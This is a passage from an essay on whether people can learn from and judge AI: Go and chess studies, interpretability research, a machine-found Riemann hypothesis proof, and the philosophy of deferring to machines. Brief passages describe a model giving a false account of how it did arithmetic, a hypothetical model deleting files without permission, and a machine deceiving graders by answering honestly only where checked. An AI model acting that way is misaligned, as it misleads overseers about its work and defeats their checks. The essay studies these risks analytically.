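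Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured what this did to professional play. They took 5.8 million moves from games played between 1950 and 2021, and had a superhuman program called KataGo choose its own move in each position. The quality of a human move is

100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human move)

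If KataGo's choice would win 55 percent of the time and the player's choice 52 percent, the player's move scores 97. To measure novelty, the researchers found the move at which each game's sequence of moves first differed from every earlier game in the records, and subtracted that move's number from 60. A game that first differed at move 10 scores 50.

Quality changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Novelty had been drifting downward, because the stock of recorded games kept growing and it took longer to do something new, but it jumped at about the same time as quality. Before the superhuman programs, a new move was on average 0.61 points worse than a familiar one, after allowing for who played it and when in the game. Afterwards the difference was 0.09 points, because familiar moves had improved by 0.60 points and new ones by 1.11.

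Shin and colleagues tested in five ways whether the players had simply memorised the machines' moves. The roughly 60 percent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice also improved. So did moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game has reached a sequence nobody has played before. Players also replied better immediately after an opponent had departed from the machine's recommendations, when a memorised sequence would have run out. The other two tests concerned novelty. New moves that KataGo would not have chosen also came earlier in the game. The trend in novelty hardly changed when Shin and colleagues added 600,000 machine moves to the records, dated just before the change, so that a player who copied one would get no credit for novelty.

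These tests make it very unlikely that memorised sequences explain everything. But players could still be remembering what the machine does in one corner and reusing it on boards that are new as a whole. The study also measured only moves, so a player who had a better feel for the game but couldn't explain it would look the same as one who understood.

Professional Go players have changed their habits on authority before. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, recounts how the great player Go Seigen criticised a popular eighth move in 1996. The move had a respectable record of wins but vanished from professional play soon afterwards. Beheim analysed 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI had changed how games begin only modestly and briefly. The two studies can be reconciled because Beheim concentrates on the first two moves, which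 can stay the same while everything after them changes.

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, by Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), gives some sign of a deeper change. The researchers measured how entangled each position is. In a highly entangled position, a player can't settle one fight without affecting others. A computer repeatedly adds a stone at a random empty point and records how KataGo's forecast changes for every group of stones and every disputed area. Areas get a strong link if they are close together and their forecasts tend to change together. The researchers then use the whole network of links to calculate how far a disturbance in one place could spread.

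Professionals now play more entangled games than they did in the 1980s and 1990s. Stronger play alone doesn't explain the change, because among today's players the stronger ones have less entangled games, while beginners create tangles by fighting at close quarters. The increase began around 2008, when programs were improving but still far weaker than professionals, and didn't peak until 2016 to 2019. Cerioli and colleagues also found that people make more errors as a balanced game goes on and fights accumulate, whereas strong programs' error rates seem to stay low. People seem to have learned to enter positions that machines still handle better.

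Learning from machines may make people's play less varied. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that players on an online chess platform, as a group, used a narrower range of openings as they gained experience with AI analysis. AI's role is less clear in Go. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review of such research, notes that the variety of openings peaked in the early 1980s and was falling long before any program could beat a professional.

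### New words and willing teachers

Grandmasters can learn from examples without explanations because they already know so much about chess. For other subjects and other people, it would help to have names for a machine's concepts and to be able to ask about them. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued that people should invent new words for these concepts. A good word would capture a distinction that affects how the machine works, at a level of detail people can use.

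In later experiments, Hewitt, Kim and colleagues taught such words to a small language model. They added a new word to its vocabulary and trained the model on examples of answers that fitted the word. Training changed only the numbers that represent the word, so the word had to connect with something the model could already do. Then they asked the model what the word meant. To check its description, they used it in place of the word in a request and saw whether the answers changed in the same way.

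Some descriptions worked even though they would have meant nothing to a person. After learning a word for very short answers, the model gave "lack" as a synonym, and asking for "lack" answers did produce short ones. But the researchers mostly chose concepts people already have, such as length, flattery and wrong answers. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people and models can use a new word in the same way than that anyone has learned a new idea by doing so.

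In 2025, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues also proposed agentic interpretability. People would talk with a model as well as studying its internals, and the model would keep track of what they know and try to teach them what they don't. Schut and colleagues similarly suggested that a chess grandmaster should be able to play a rejected move against AlphaZero and see how it replies. The player could then find out why their own idea fails, which AlphaZero's best line alone can't show. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that game-playing models can already justify their moves in English.

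A conversation like this gives up some completeness and depends on the model's cooperation. Kim and colleagues accept that it is less suitable when a model might be deceiving people and the stakes are high. It is also awkward to test, because the person's questions and misunderstandings are part of the process.

Even a cooperative model can give a false account of how it works. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, the method taught in school. A pupil who believed this would learn a good way to add, but not the way the model did it. That might not matter to someone who only wants to understand the arithmetic, but it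 could matter a great deal to someone who wants to know how the model will behave next time.

### Concepts with no human counterpart

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) asks whether language models might use some distinctions that correspond to no human concept. It calls these xeno-representations, and no phrase would adequately describe one. The differences between human languages are milder. For example, Russian has separate basic words for light blue and dark blue, but an English speaker can see the difference and describe it in a phrase.

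Researchers could still experiment on a representation they cannot interpret. They might locate a pattern of activity in a model, record when it appears, strengthen or suppress it, and measure how the model's answers change. Pierucci and colleagues therefore separate identifying a representation from interpreting it. If a nameless pattern always appeared shortly before a model deleted files without permission, engineers could set an alarm for it. A safety test built only from human categories, such as deception or the pursuit of power, might miss the pattern.

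They support the possibility with an argument about infinity. There are only as many finite descriptions as there are whole numbers, because one can list them all in order of length. But if a system has infinitely many possible internal states, there are more ways to divide those states into two groups than there are whole numbers, so most of the divisions have no description.

The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't prove much about AI. The same argument shows that most sets of whole numbers have no finite description, and that doesn't make arithmetic alien to us. A model running on a real computer also has only finitely many states. Pierucci and colleagues accept that experiments are needed to find out whether trained models use any distinctions beyond human concepts.

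It would be hard to settle by experiment whether some of a machine's concepts are beyond human understanding. When researchers fail to interpret a pattern, it may be meaningless, they may have isolated it badly, or they may need a concept they don't have yet. The last case would be cognitive closure only if no person could ever acquire the concept. Chess grandmasters apparently learned some of AlphaZero's ideas, even though those ideas had no settled names.

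### From small networks to the largest models

The clearest successes come from systems far smaller or narrower than the leading models of 2026. There is good evidence that researchers can find familiar concepts in large language models. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model of the time. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers amplified it, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. They believed they had found only part of what the model represented.

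Tracing how such features combine to produce an answer is harder. Lindsey and colleagues reported in 2025 that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Newer techniques translate a model's internal activity directly into sentences. Pierucci and colleagues describe one that also tries to reconstruct the activity from the sentences alone, so that researchers can measure how much information the translation lost. Some of that information might be concepts we have no words for, but a poor translation would lose information too.

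It is much less certain that people could learn new ideas from a large general model by these methods. Schut and colleagues say their approach could be a framework for other systems, but they tried it only on AlphaZero. Chess made their task easier in several ways. AlphaZero's search labelled every line of play as better or worse, and its moves could be used to mark people's answers. Game results also show everyone else whether a new idea is worth learning. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) argues that people adopt machine discoveries when the advantage is obvious. If a machine had a new concept for understanding recessions, it might take decades to find out whether the economists who learned it made better decisions. A mathematician who learned a new concept could test it much sooner by trying to prove something with it.

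## Mathematical proofs that no person has read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The proof is correct, but as of early December nobody had read it. The hypothesis was more than 160 years old, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their subject. A week before the release, forecasters still expected a solution around 2035, according to a comment quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

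The hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Near a large number *t*, roughly one number in ln *t* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these chances as far as a million predicts about 78,627 primes. The true number is 78,498, so the prediction is off by about 130. If π(*x*) is the number of primes up to *x* and li(*x*) is the prediction, the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that

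|π(*x*) − li(*x*)| < √*x* × ln *x* / (8π)

for every *x* from 2,657 upward. At a million, the limit on the right is about 550.

Bernhard Riemann himself stated the hypothesis in terms of the points where the zeta function equals zero. He suspected that all of these zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have a real part of exactly 1/2, which puts them on a single line. A zero to the right of that line would make the prediction about primes less accurate. Alpöge proved the hypothesis for the zeta function and for a family of related functions that describe primes of a particular kind, such as those ending in 7. Mathematicians call this wider result the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

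He released the proof only as code for the proof assistant Lean, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, that is seven times the size of Mathlib, the library where Lean users collect standard mathematics, and only one file contained comments. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib declared "full confidence" in the proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that their checks answered four questions the number theorist Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier: whether the Lean statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, whether the code runs without errors, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean.

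Others repeated the checks, including Sutherland (2026) in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* and Rubinstein (2026) in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. In Rubinstein's run, a second, independently written checker accepted all 1,484,729 declarations the theorems depend on.

*Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a prose version of the proof is about 60,000 pages long, and that Alpöge first said it was more than 250,000 but called that figure a joke three days later. At 20 pages a day, the prose version would take over eight years to read. Alpöge hasn't mastered all of it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes his admission that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and Buzzard's remark that "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

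People can use the theorem anyway. For decades mathematicians have proved results that begin "if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true", and those that need only the version Alpöge proved now hold without the "if". In 1976, for example, Gary Miller described a way to show that a number *n* is not prime by testing it against smaller numbers. The hypothesis guarantees that if *n* is not prime, testing it against the numbers below 2(ln *n*)² will show this. For a 300-digit number, that means fewer than a million tests. A programmer who knows the theorem is true can rely on this guarantee without knowing why it is true.

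### What people know about the argument

Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who worked on a simpler relative of the hypothesis. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial with a repeated zero at each solution, meaning that its first few derivatives are zero there too. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero ten times over, the equation has at most ten solutions.

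This trick is hard to use on ordinary primes because whole numbers have no derivatives. Alpöge and Claude used divisibility instead. They constructed quantities divisible by high powers of certain primes, using long chains of an operation called a theta lift, which turns one highly symmetrical function into another. The benefit of a chain grows in proportion to its length, but the drawback grows with the square of the length. For primes up to *x*, the best compromise is a chain of about √*x* lifts.

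They then found upper and lower bounds on the size of a family of these objects. The lower bound is a many-dimensional version of the fact that every nonzero integer is at least 1 in size. The largest term is the same in both bounds, so it cancels, and the remaining terms limit the error in a count of primes.

Nearly all the difficulty is in establishing this limit, and the final steps are easier. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas by Bartosz Naskręcki, explains that a zero to the right of the line would eventually push the error past the limit. A symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros to the left.

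A mathematician could learn this outline in an evening. But the outline doesn't explain why the high powers of primes divide those quantities, or why the costs don't grow faster. Someone who knew only the outline would have trouble saying whether the method would work for another function.

### Getting the argument out of the code

Volunteers began analyzing the code within days. Jay reports that they found the final argument makes up only 6.6 percent of it. The rest builds the tools, many of which are established theories that nobody had yet put into Lean. So much of the 17 million lines is mathematics that somebody already understands. The volunteers also tried deleting everything the final theorems didn't use, but this removed only about 8 percent, and what remained never compiled.

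On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a complete rewrite. The short edition has about 76,000 lines, and a longer one has about 300,000 and comes with explanations and a guide for human readers. Rubinstein confirmed that the short edition proves the same five theorems as the original. Jay estimates that it would fill fewer than 1,300 pages of prose, but that conversion relies on the joke figure of 250,000 pages. Using 60,000 instead gives about 310 pages. Neither estimate is very reliable, because the short edition probably packs more into each line.

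Rubinstein also worked with several AI models to write a guide to the original proof. The guide grew from 164 pages to 265 overnight. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. McBurnett lists Rubinstein's later 45-page outline of the shortened proof and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola that identifies exactly which steps it accepts without proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes how hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about the proof.

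The company Axiom has already extended the method to a wider family of number systems, though its result still assumes three published theorems. Extending a method is normally good evidence that people understand it, but Axiom builds AI for mathematics, so this extension may show only that machines can extend the method. All this happened in about two weeks, so it is too soon to tell whether people will be able to explain every part of the argument.

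### The proof written by hand

On the day Alpöge released his proof, Vakil (2026, *Hurried Announcement*) posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that aimed to prove the same hypothesis without AI. Vakil wrote that Brian Conrad had been examining the draft for months and that it looked good so far. The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the writing before announcing anything. On the day the draft was posted, Conrad said it would need major revisions before anyone could judge whether the approach would work. According to Mowshowitz, Masullo himself says the manuscript is far from ready.

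McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their AI coding agents then translated the draft into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. Many of these may be slips that Masullo could repair. The more serious problem is that the whole argument depends on one step that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so the draft doesn't yet prove the hypothesis.

People with the right training can follow Masullo's argument, which made it possible to say where it fails. Yet after months of expert reading his supporters were still hopeful, whereas translating the argument into Lean exposed the problem within ten days. Being able to follow a long argument seems to be weaker evidence that it is correct than mathematicians would like.

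### Results that people absorbed faster

Some other AI results of 2026 were much easier to understand, and the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is the simplest to check. The conjecture concerns rules that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. For example, one such rule sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*), and another undoes it by sending (*x*, *y*) to (*x* − *y*², *y*). A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much a rule stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial rule can undo the first.

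The counterexample has three variables. With *u* standing for 1 + *xy*, it turns (*x*, *y*, *z*) into these three numbers:

*u*³*z* + *y*²*u*(3*u* + 1)

*y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²(3*u* + 1)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the rule sends both (0, 2, −16) and (1, −1, 5) to (0, 2, 0), so it can't be undone. Adding variables that the rule leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. Anyone who knows school algebra can check the two points in a few minutes, and a student who knows some calculus can work out the determinant in an afternoon. These checks settle the conjecture, but they don't show how anyone could have thought of the polynomials.

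The unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, is to find how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs. Since 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², each point well inside a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65 grid spacings. Scaling the grid so that this distance becomes 1 gives about eight unit pairs for every point. Numbers that can be written as a sum of two squares in more ways give more pairs, but the number of pairs per point grows very slowly with *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. More exactly, for any fixed ε above zero, the number of unit pairs should stay below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough.

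In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by showing that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with more than *n*^(1+δ) pairs exactly one unit apart. The model kept the idea behind the grid but took its points from richer number systems. Nine mathematicians were able to explain the argument fairly quickly in a companion paper because its tools came from algebraic number theory, which some of them knew well. Mathematicians learned that these tools could solve a problem about points in the plane.

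The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, one of 377 results that OpenAI announced on 6 October, is a closer comparison with the Riemann proof. The hypothesis allows zeros off Riemann's line, but none within a fixed distance of the points with real part 1. The error in the predicted number of primes up to *x* then grows no faster than about *x*^θ, for some fixed θ below 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported 13 days after the announcement that human experts had worked through the proof, including Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it used. The proof needed no new concepts, and Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Radziwiłł said that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

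Whether experts can understand a proof seems to depend a great deal on whether they already know the mathematics in it. Radziwiłł and Dunn had invented some of the mathematics they were reading. The full Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years, according to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, so each specialist knows only part of it. The form of the release matters too, since readers had nowhere to start in 17 million lines of code with almost no comments.

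A proof written by a machine can still be readable. In June 2026 a project called First Proof tested four AI systems on ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. Referees judged correctness and exposition, and for seven of the problems at least one solution needed no more than minor revisions.

The famous cases also give too optimistic an impression, because experts choose which proofs to work through. McBurnett downloaded all the formal proofs in OpenAI's October release and checked that they were internally consistent, but added, "not that I understood any of them".

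### From a proof to a textbook

Three months before the Riemann proof, Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, warned that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, divides the work of solving a problem into five stages:

1. Generation: a person or a machine finds a proof. AI may make this the easy part.
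2. Verification: somebody establishes that the proof is correct. Proofs could arrive faster than people can check them. A website that collects Erdős's problems already has dozens of AI-written submissions, many of which no expert has offered to vouch for.
3. Exposition: somebody writes an account that others can follow. Verified proofs could pile up here, waiting for a readable version.
4. Publication: referees and editors examine the account, and other mathematicians start to accept it and use it. Even if every paper were correct and well written, there could be far more than volunteer referees can handle.
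5. Canonicalisation: mathematicians restate the result in its natural generality, find its "right proof rather than its first proof", connect it to other results and teach it. There could be too many published results for anyone to do this.

Proof assistants speed up the second stage, verification, but this leaves more proofs waiting at the later stages. The Riemann proof was verified in a day and is now in the third stage. Tao calls the later work digestion, which means turning a correct result into something a community can explain, teach and build on. He thinks canonicalisation is the slowest and most valuable stage, partly because many applications become possible only after it. AI systems also depend on it, because they learn mathematics from theories that people have organised.

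William Thurston, another Fields medallist, had seen a smaller version of this problem that didn't involve AI. In his essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he recalls proving a series of results early in his career about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He wrote them up in a style that few people could follow. Other mathematicians soon advised students to avoid the subject because he was "cleaning it out", and people left the field even though much remained to be done. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into giving others the background they needed. Large numbers of machine proofs could presumably drive people out of many fields in the same way.

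Better writing would help, but Tao warns that a proof can also be too polished. People tend to leave traces of the parts they found hard, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. Tao learned this from Jean Bourgain's papers, which frustrated him when he was young but eventually helped him understand how Bourgain thought. An AI system can make the routine and difficult steps equally smooth. Current models also tend to dwell on trivialities and hurry past what is new. For example, Alpöge found that the first theorem in a prose version of the Riemann proof began with the observation that a number other than 1/2 must be either larger or smaller than 1/2.

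Naskręcki's atlas is useful for this reason. It is far less complete than the code, but it tells people where the difficulty is.

Mathematicians have had little incentive to do this kind of work, since most of the credit goes to whoever proves a theorem first. In an essay that McBurnett discusses, Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch compare mathematics to a city that uses gold as money and is visited by strangers who can make it. They expect explaining and teaching to bring the recognition that proving theorems used to bring. McBurnett is encouraged that AI is already drafting and checking much of the explanatory work on the Riemann proof. AI can speed up exposition, but the later stages also depend on how fast people learn.

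### Whether an unread proof is a proof

Mathematicians and philosophers argued about the proof of the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed that any map needing five colours would have to contain one of almost 2,000 arrangements of countries. A computer then showed that none of these arrangements could occur in the smallest map needing five colours. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that nobody could read and check the whole proof, so people had to believe the theorem partly on experimental evidence.

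Twenty years later, other mathematicians had cut the list to 633 arrangements, still far too many to check by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof, which removed most of the remaining doubt about correctness but did not further explain why the theorem is true. Efforts to make a proof understandable can therefore stall. The Riemann proof may be more hopeful, because much of its code consists of general theories that people can learn, whereas the four colour proof has a short plan followed by hundreds of separate cases.

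Thurston thought the dispute over Appel and Haken's proof arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, as well as know that it was, and had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct. He argued that mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics, and that counting theorems doesn't measure this. By that standard, the Riemann proof had achieved little when Lean accepted it, though efforts to explain it have achieved more since.

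De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* and argue that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable. They say a proof is special because a person can in principle go through it and see that the theorem is true without taking anyone's word for it. They admit that ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes, but other mathematicians can understand them well enough to find the faults.

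They are right that Lean's check gives people no insight into the theorem. But relying on it differs from taking an expert's word, because anyone with a suitable computer can repeat the check using several independently written programs. Their definition is also awkward, because if a team finished reading the shortened code next year, the same lines would go from being a non-proof to being a proof, although nothing about the theorem had changed. It seems clearer to say that Alpöge and Claude have proved the Riemann hypothesis and that people don't yet understand the proof.

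Tao suggests a more practical rule of thumb, that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would treat a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete, even after formal verification. Alpöge doesn't yet meet that standard for the whole argument, but he says he intends to learn it, speak about it and write it up properly.

Two declarations published in 2026 were meant to influence how people use AI in mathematics. The Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, makes 23 recommendations, including that mathematicians disclose their tools, make work easier to review, credit the sources of their ideas and reserve authorship for people. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but objected to companies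 using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving them is only a proxy for understanding. Tao makes the same point in his essay. Solving a hard problem used to also produce new techniques, trained students and textbooks, so mathematicians could use solutions as a rough measure of these other benefits. That measure no longer works when a machine produces only the solution.

Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, took a more relaxed view in an essay published in 2000. He expected computers to be better than people at proving theorems by the end of the 21st century. Before then, he imagined, people would have the ideas and computers would do the technical work. Eventually, he thought, mathematicians might mainly learn to use theorem-proving machines well and find interesting applications for the results. That would suit people who mainly want answers, but it would give up most of what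 Thurston valued.

### What carries over to other subjects

Answers that nobody understands are unusually safe to use in mathematics. A theorem includes the exact conditions under which it applies, so someone can use it correctly without knowing why it is true. A new drug or an economic plan has no complete list of the conditions under which it will work, so people have to work out when it might fail, and they usually need to understand it to do that.

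Mathematicians can also compare an explanation with something they know to be correct. If Rubinstein's guide describes a step wrongly, a reader can check it against the Lean code. If an AI system gave a fluent but false account of why a drug works, doctors might believe it for years, because a successful trial would show only that the drug helped the people who took it.

Mathematicians can also take ten years to digest the Riemann proof without anyone coming to harm, but a hospital or a government may have to act on a machine's advice before anyone has worked out the reasons for it. Where there is no formal check, expert reading may be the best test available, even though it can miss a gap like the one in Masullo's draft.

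## When to defer to a machine one cannot follow

Doctors and officials who can't wait for an explanation of a machine's advice have to decide whether to act on it without one. Deference means adopting another's judgment on a question in place of one's own, and people defer to each other all the time. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists things he believes without the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of the carburettor. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but life is too short to gather it for all of them.

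Hardwig, a philosopher, argues that it is rational for him to hold a belief if he has good reason to think somebody else has good reasons for it, even if he couldn't follow those reasons. For example, he struggled with first-year calculus and doubts he could ever have the evidence for relativity himself. If beliefs like this were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more. He concludes that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational, because a patient who reads up a little and makes their own diagnosis will usually do worse than the doctor.

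Experts also depend on each other for results they can't follow. Hardwig describes a physics experiment whose report had 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent some 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team measured 300,000 events to find the 47 it wanted. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how a given number in the report came about.

Machines are harder to fit into this argument. Hardwig says that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. In the physics experiment, the evidence was spread among many people, but people had it. If a neural network recommends a drug and nobody has identified the reason, the chain ends at the network, and people have only its record of being right. Hardwig also lets a layperson refuse to defer when an expert seems to be lying or biased. He thinks such suspicions matter less among fellow experts, who can test each other's arguments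 and will catch the dishonest ones. A superintelligence would have no human equals to test its arguments.

### Choosing an adviser

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks a layperson's trust need not be as blind as Hardwig makes it sound. Someone who can't judge a claim may still have evidence about which of two experts to believe. He discusses five sources of such evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals such as degrees and ratings, signs of bias, and past results.

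Arguments can help even a listener who can't assess them. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman is more doubtful about quick, smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can give those too. A language model's fluency is almost no evidence that it is right, since it writes fluently either way.

Agreement between advisers adds support only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose two advisers are each right 80 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent and they give the same answer, that answer is right 94 percent of the time. If the second repeats whatever the first says, their shared answer is right only 80 percent of the time. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he says, so their agreement adds no evidence, however many of them there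 are. He shows that a second adviser's agreement adds support only if that adviser is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

Agreement among a thousand copies of one AI model adds little evidence, much as a guru's followers add little by repeating what he says. Different models are only partly independent, because companies train them on much of the same text. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time.

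For a machine, the closest equivalent to an academic degree is a good result from an independent evaluator, who can vouch only for abilities they know how to test. Funding can also bias research. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs in which 38 percent of the studies with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. AI companies have a similar interest in people trusting their products. But a machine may also have acquired aims in training that its makers don't know about, and financial records would not reveal those aims.

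Past results may be the best evidence a layperson has of expertise. Goldman asks how someone who knows no astronomy could judge an astronomer, and answers that ordinary people can sometimes check a claim later even if they can't assess it today. Only an expert can say now whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Past results are just as useful for judging machines, provided that the answers eventually become known and the next question is like the earlier ones.

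### Whether a better judgment should replace one's own

Suppose the evidence is good and the adviser is clearly better. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that the fact that an authority believes something should then replace a person's own reasons about it, a view called preemptionism. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski, 2014), she says she wants to defend belief on authority, including the teaching authority of the Catholic Church, to people who value their autonomy.

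The main argument for preemptionism is based on track records. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) traces it to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. If I always follow an adviser who is right more often than I am, I'll be right as often as the adviser. If I follow the advice only when it seems sensible to me, I bring back some of my own errors.

Jäger, who rejects preemptionism as a general rule, replies that an authority may have overlooked something. He retells a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully worked out a route that required flying at 9,500 feet. His instructor said "Nonsense", told him that 5,500 feet on a different route was enough, gave no reason and took off. Bocheński followed him. But the instructor might not have considered Bocheński's reasons for choosing the greater height, and those reasons might have been good.

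Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies this debate to what he calls artificial epistemic authorities, AI systems that are reliably better placed than their users to find the truth in some field. He thinks the usual objections to preemptionism are stronger for machines. A system with an impressive record may seem to have considered everything, and it doesn't hesitate or show doubt as a human expert might. A doctor who drops their own reasoning for an unexplained verdict is also left with no reasoning.

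Lange says people should treat the machine's answer as a weighty reason alongside their own. In practice, they should defer by default and reconsider when the question is outside the field where the machine has proved reliable, when the machine shows bias or repeated errors, when a comparably reliable person or machine disagrees, or when the user has a reason the machine plausibly missed. The last case is easier to handle than it was for Bocheński, because the user can usually tell the machine the reason and ask again.

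### A thousand yes-or-no questions

A calculation shows how much a person's judgment can add to a machine's. Suppose the machine is right on 99 percent of yes-or-no questions and the person on 80 percent. In the first column of numbers below, their errors are independent. In the second, the machine errs only on questions that the person also gets wrong.

| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Machine errs only where the person does |
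|---|---|---|
| Both right | 792 | 800 |
| Only the machine right | 198 | 190 |
| Only the person right | 8 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 10 |

With independent errors, they disagree on 206 questions. The chance that the machine is right in a disagreement is

(0.99 × 0.20) / (0.99 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.80) = 0.198 / 0.206 ≈ 0.96

Suppose that a machine answers 99% of 1,000 questions correctly, a person answers 80% correctly, and their errors are independent. If the person overrode the machine at every disagreement, they would correct 8 wrong answers and spoil 198 right ones. Before the person disagrees, the odds that the machine is right are 99 to 1. The disagreement divides those odds by four, to about 25 to 1. The person should override the machine only when their own odds of being right on that question are better than 99 to 1. Even someone who was almost infallible on a tenth of the questions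 would cut the machine's errors only from ten to about nine, unless most of its errors were in that tenth.

On most questions Zagzebski and Lange would recommend the same answer but differ over how confident to be in it. After disagreeing with the machine, a doctor who follows Zagzebski and lets its judgment replace their own stays 99 percent sure that it is right, whereas a doctor who follows Lange and weighs both judgments is 96 percent sure. If an operation is worth the risk only above 98 percent, the first doctor operates and the second orders another test. Lange's view seems better here, because the disagreement carries information. Eight of the machine's ten errors are among the 206 cases where the doctors disagreed with it. A hospital that could afford a second test for one patient in five could find most of the errors by testing the patients in those cases, even though the doctors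 would be wrong to overrule the machine on their own judgment.

All this changes if the machine errs only where the person can't tell, as in the last column of the table. The machine is still right 99 percent of the time, and overriding it only does harm, but the person catches none of its errors. They agree on 810 questions and are both wrong on ten of them, so an answer they share is right 98.8 percent of the time, slightly less often than the machine's answers in general. An organisation that required a person to sign off on every decision would spend money on the check without preventing any errors.

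The 99 percent figure might also be wrong. Suppose the machine errs on 100 questions in a thousand, and the people who grade it can recognise only ten of those errors. They will record an accuracy of 99 percent when it is really 90. A machine that misled people on purpose could produce such a record by answering honestly wherever they could check. Or it could have a true accuracy of 99 percent and save its ten false answers for the questions that mattered most. The average wouldn't reveal this, because it counts advice about a headache and advice about a pandemic equally. The best protection is to grade the machine by results that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether the patient recovered or the power stayed on, though this doesn't help with a disaster that can happen only once.

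### Someone who can be questioned

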